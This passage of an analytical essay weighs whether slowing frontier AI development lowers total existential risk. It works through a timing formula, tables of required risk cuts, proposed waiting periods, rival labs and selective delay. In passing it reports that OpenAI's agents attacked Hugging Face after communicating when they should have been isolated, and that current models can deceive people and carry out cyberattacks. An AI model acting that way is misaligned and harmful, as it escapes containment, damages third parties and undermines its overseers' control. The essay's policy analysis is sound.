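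On 30 November, Amodei proposed a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that would require risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators, and limit the pace of AI development. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve future models. Until such a law exists, Anthropic will observe a 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next major model by at least six weeks. OpenAI's leaders replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

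### What a two-year delay must achieve

Let p be the transition risk today, p₂ the transition risk after a two-year delay and d, as before, the yearly hazard that AI would remove. By the timing rule, the delay lowers total risk if:

p₂ < 1 − (1 − p) · e^(2d)

If p is 10% and d is 0.1% a year, AI risk must fall below 9.82%, a cut of about 0.18 percentage points. If d is 1% a year, it must fall below 8.18%, a cut of about 1.8 points. The required cut depends on the starting risk as well:

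| AI risk p today | Cut needed if d = 0.1% | Cut needed if d = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 points, a fifth of the risk | 2.0 points, which is impossible |
| 10% | 0.18 points, 1.8% of the risk | 1.8 points, 18% of the risk |
| 50% | 0.10 points, 0.2% of the risk | 1.0 points, 2% of the risk |

Most published estimates of the non-AI hazard are much closer to 0.1% a year than to 1%. The higher figure would make sense if existing AI systems had already made pandemics or wars far more likely.

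McAleese guessed in 2022 that a year of research removes about 2% of the starting AI risk. At that rate, two years of research would lower a 10% risk to 9.6%, which is enough to justify the delay at the lower background hazard but not at the higher one. Amodei's claim is much stronger. If "greatly reduce" means halving that 10% risk, a two-year delay lowers total risk as long as the background hazard is below 2.7% a year.

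The rule also gives the slowest pace of safety research that would justify waiting. If research reduced a 10% risk to zero at a steady pace, a two-year delay would break even when the full reduction took about 110 years at the lower hazard, or 11 years at the higher one.

### How much time the current measures would buy

The measures proposed in November would delay AI by much less than two years. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project modelled their effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). For the two waiting periods, the table shows how much later AI would become able to automate nearly all white-collar work. For the pretraining delay, it shows how much later dangerous capabilities in general would arrive. The last two columns apply the timing rule with p at 10%:

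| Measure | Median delay | Cut in p needed if d = 0.1% | Cut in p needed if d = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait | 3.5–5 months | 0.03–0.04 points | 0.3–0.4 points |
| 14-day wait | 4 weeks | 0.007 points | 0.07 points |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days | Under 0.001 points | Under 0.01 points |

The figures for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in the AI models. Lifland calls these assumptions generous. His estimates are very uncertain, and he thinks the model slightly understates the effect of postponing pretraining. That effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the wait.

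Such short delays need very little progress in safety to be worthwhile, but they leave little time to make any. Olle Häggström compares the AI race to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the only safe response is to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude remain before AI reaches a critical level. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks.

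It is also hard to know whether a company has slowed down at all. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic's own documents show when it had planned to begin training. Anthropic had already told investors about the postponement in October, before its stock market listing, and it kept releasing products. Because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, the article accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something.

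### What more time could be used for

A delay lowers AI risk only if people use it for work, such as improving security, that would not otherwise be finished in time. According to UA.News, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, monitoring and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. The company says it has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, where they are harder to steal. These self-reported figures don't show how much the risk has fallen. But moving the staff could do more good than a two- or three-day delay would suggest, because their work also makes later models safer.

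The incidents of 2026 also exposed faults that engineers can work on. Amodei attributes some of Anthropic's incidents partly to broken training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) that the company failed to filter out. Better filtering takes staff time but no scientific breakthrough. OpenAI's agents were able to attack Hugging Face partly because they could communicate when they should have been isolated, which is a failure of containment as well as alignment. Other faults may be much harder to fix, since Amodei says researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models.

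Outside evaluation needs time too. If a company starts using a new model as soon as training ends, evaluators have little chance to find a problem first. Anthropic has begun to let in outside evaluators, but thezvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies are not giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. More time will help less if evaluators can't see what they need to.

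People could also use a delay to reduce the background hazard. Noahpinion, an economics blog, mentions better security around biological laboratories as one precaution that a slowdown might allow. If a government improved laboratory security during the delay, there would be less background hazard for AI to remove, so AI risk would not have to fall as far to justify waiting.

### Whether safety research needs newer models

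Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He compares safety research on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models were not capable enough to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Today's models can do both, so he expects to learn a great deal from them. But in two years, today's models might seem as uninformative as those from 2023, if the most dangerous failures appear only in systems that nobody has built yet.

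In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI systems working as researchers had mitigated all ten of the alignment failures they targeted. This gives some support to a slowdown, because it suggests that safety research can now make real progress within a year or two. But if AI does the research, better models may do it faster, and a company that stopped improving its models would lose that advantage.

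On balance, the experiment supports a delay during which safety researchers can use the newest models. Anthropic's 14-day wait allows this because it exempts alignment and security work. The experiment is weaker evidence about p, since fixing ten known failures is easier than finding one nobody has noticed, and a more capable model may fail in new ways.

Lifland doubts that one or two years would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, even with AI speeding up the research. A two-year delay could still help if progress is steady. If research would eliminate a 10% risk at a steady pace over ten years, the first two years would remove 2 points, just enough to justify waiting even if other dangers carried a 1% risk each year. If nearly all the benefit would come in the last two years, a shorter delay would mostly add exposure to those other dangers.

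### Accumulated computing power and less careful developers

Companies may keep buying chips during a delay and then advance very quickly when it ends. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available to run AI grows 2.5-fold a year, or about sixfold in two years. If this let developers finish the remaining work in half the time, and the danger rose more than in proportion to speed (ζ = 1.5), AI risk would rise from 10% to 13.8%. Safety research would then have to remove more than a quarter of that risk to bring it back to 10%.

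A wait that applies to every new model is less likely than a single pause to end in such a rush, as long as it stays in force. Lifland's group would rather limit the computing power companies may use for AI research. Such a limit would keep accumulated chips out of that research, and regulators could relax it gradually.

Rivals are a more serious problem, since a company that slows down alone may be overtaken. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among AI developers that no company can risk slowing down alone. A law that bound every American company would remove the danger of being overtaken by an American rival, but not by a Chinese one.

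Amodei hopes to protect the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. The New Indian Express, drawing on a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, doubts that this would be enough. In the model, if the leader pauses while the country behind still sees a chance to win, the country behind speeds up. It stops racing when it becomes more worried about a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Sharing evidence from incidents such as the Hugging Face attack might therefore slow China more than export controls would.

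The next table shows how far AI risk must fall from 10% during a two-year delay if a less careful rival might build a superintelligence first. It assumes that the rival's system carries a 20% risk and that, without the delay, the more careful developer would be first:

| Yearly chance that the rival is first | AI risk must fall below, if d = 0.1% | AI risk must fall below, if d = 1% |
|---|---|---|
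| 0% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| 5% | 8.7% | 7.0% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 2.0% |

If the rival's system carried a 50% risk and the yearly chance was 20%, the delay would raise total risk even if the careful developer used it to make its own system perfectly safe.

The strongest case made in 2026 that delay raises total risk combines these two dangers. Bostrom argued in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a pause just short of AGI would prolong the period in which AI helps attackers but cannot yet protect everyone. Amodei thinks carefully built AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. He rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In the table's bottom-right cell, where both dangers are high, research would have to remove four fifths of the risk in two years, which seems unlikely.

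This case is strong against a long pause by careful developers alone, but much weaker against a delay shorter than their lead, because the rival would then have little chance of finishing first. Nobody knows exactly how long that lead is. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said in a panel discussion reported by VOA that China was behind but close enough to believe it could catch up. Lifland thinks safety requires many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If China was determined to race anyway, he would resume research, but only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing.

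Amodei also says his strategy does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

### Delaying only the most dangerous capabilities

The calculations so far treat AI as one technology that arrives all at once. Delaying all AI would also delay systems that could design vaccines, find software vulnerabilities or detect outbreaks. A selective delay would hold back only the most dangerous capabilities, such as AI that can build its own successor without human help, and allow these protective uses to continue.

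This makes a delay easier to justify. If protective AI could remove half the background hazard without a superintelligence, a two-year delay would prolong exposure to only the other half. With p at 10%, the required cut would fall from 0.18 to 0.09 points if the full hazard is 0.1% a year, and from 1.8 to 0.9 points if it is 1%. These figures assume that the protection works from the start of the delay. Vaccine factories and disease monitoring take years to build, so the required cut would fall by less unless governments had already begun building them.

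Amodei's waiting period would delay only some uses of a new model. Companies would wait to use it for improving other models, but it could help design vaccines on its first day. Postponing pretraining is less selective because it delays everything the next model could do. A 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence alone, and had more than 50,000 signatories according to AI Safety Newsletter.

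Selective delay would also preserve more of AI's ordinary benefits. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the speakers discuss how many cancer cures might be lost to an 18-month pause. The lives those cures could save matter a great deal in deciding whether to slow down, but they don't count toward total existential risk.

Dangerous and protective work can be hard to tell apart. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety research and what counts as improving a model's capabilities. An experiment that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, may count as both.

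Enforcing that line in another country would be harder still. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit nuclear missiles because satellites could count them. But as The New Indian Express points out, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where an AI is answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. A selective AI agreement would need inspectors inside the data centres, and nothing the United States and China have agreed so far provides for them.
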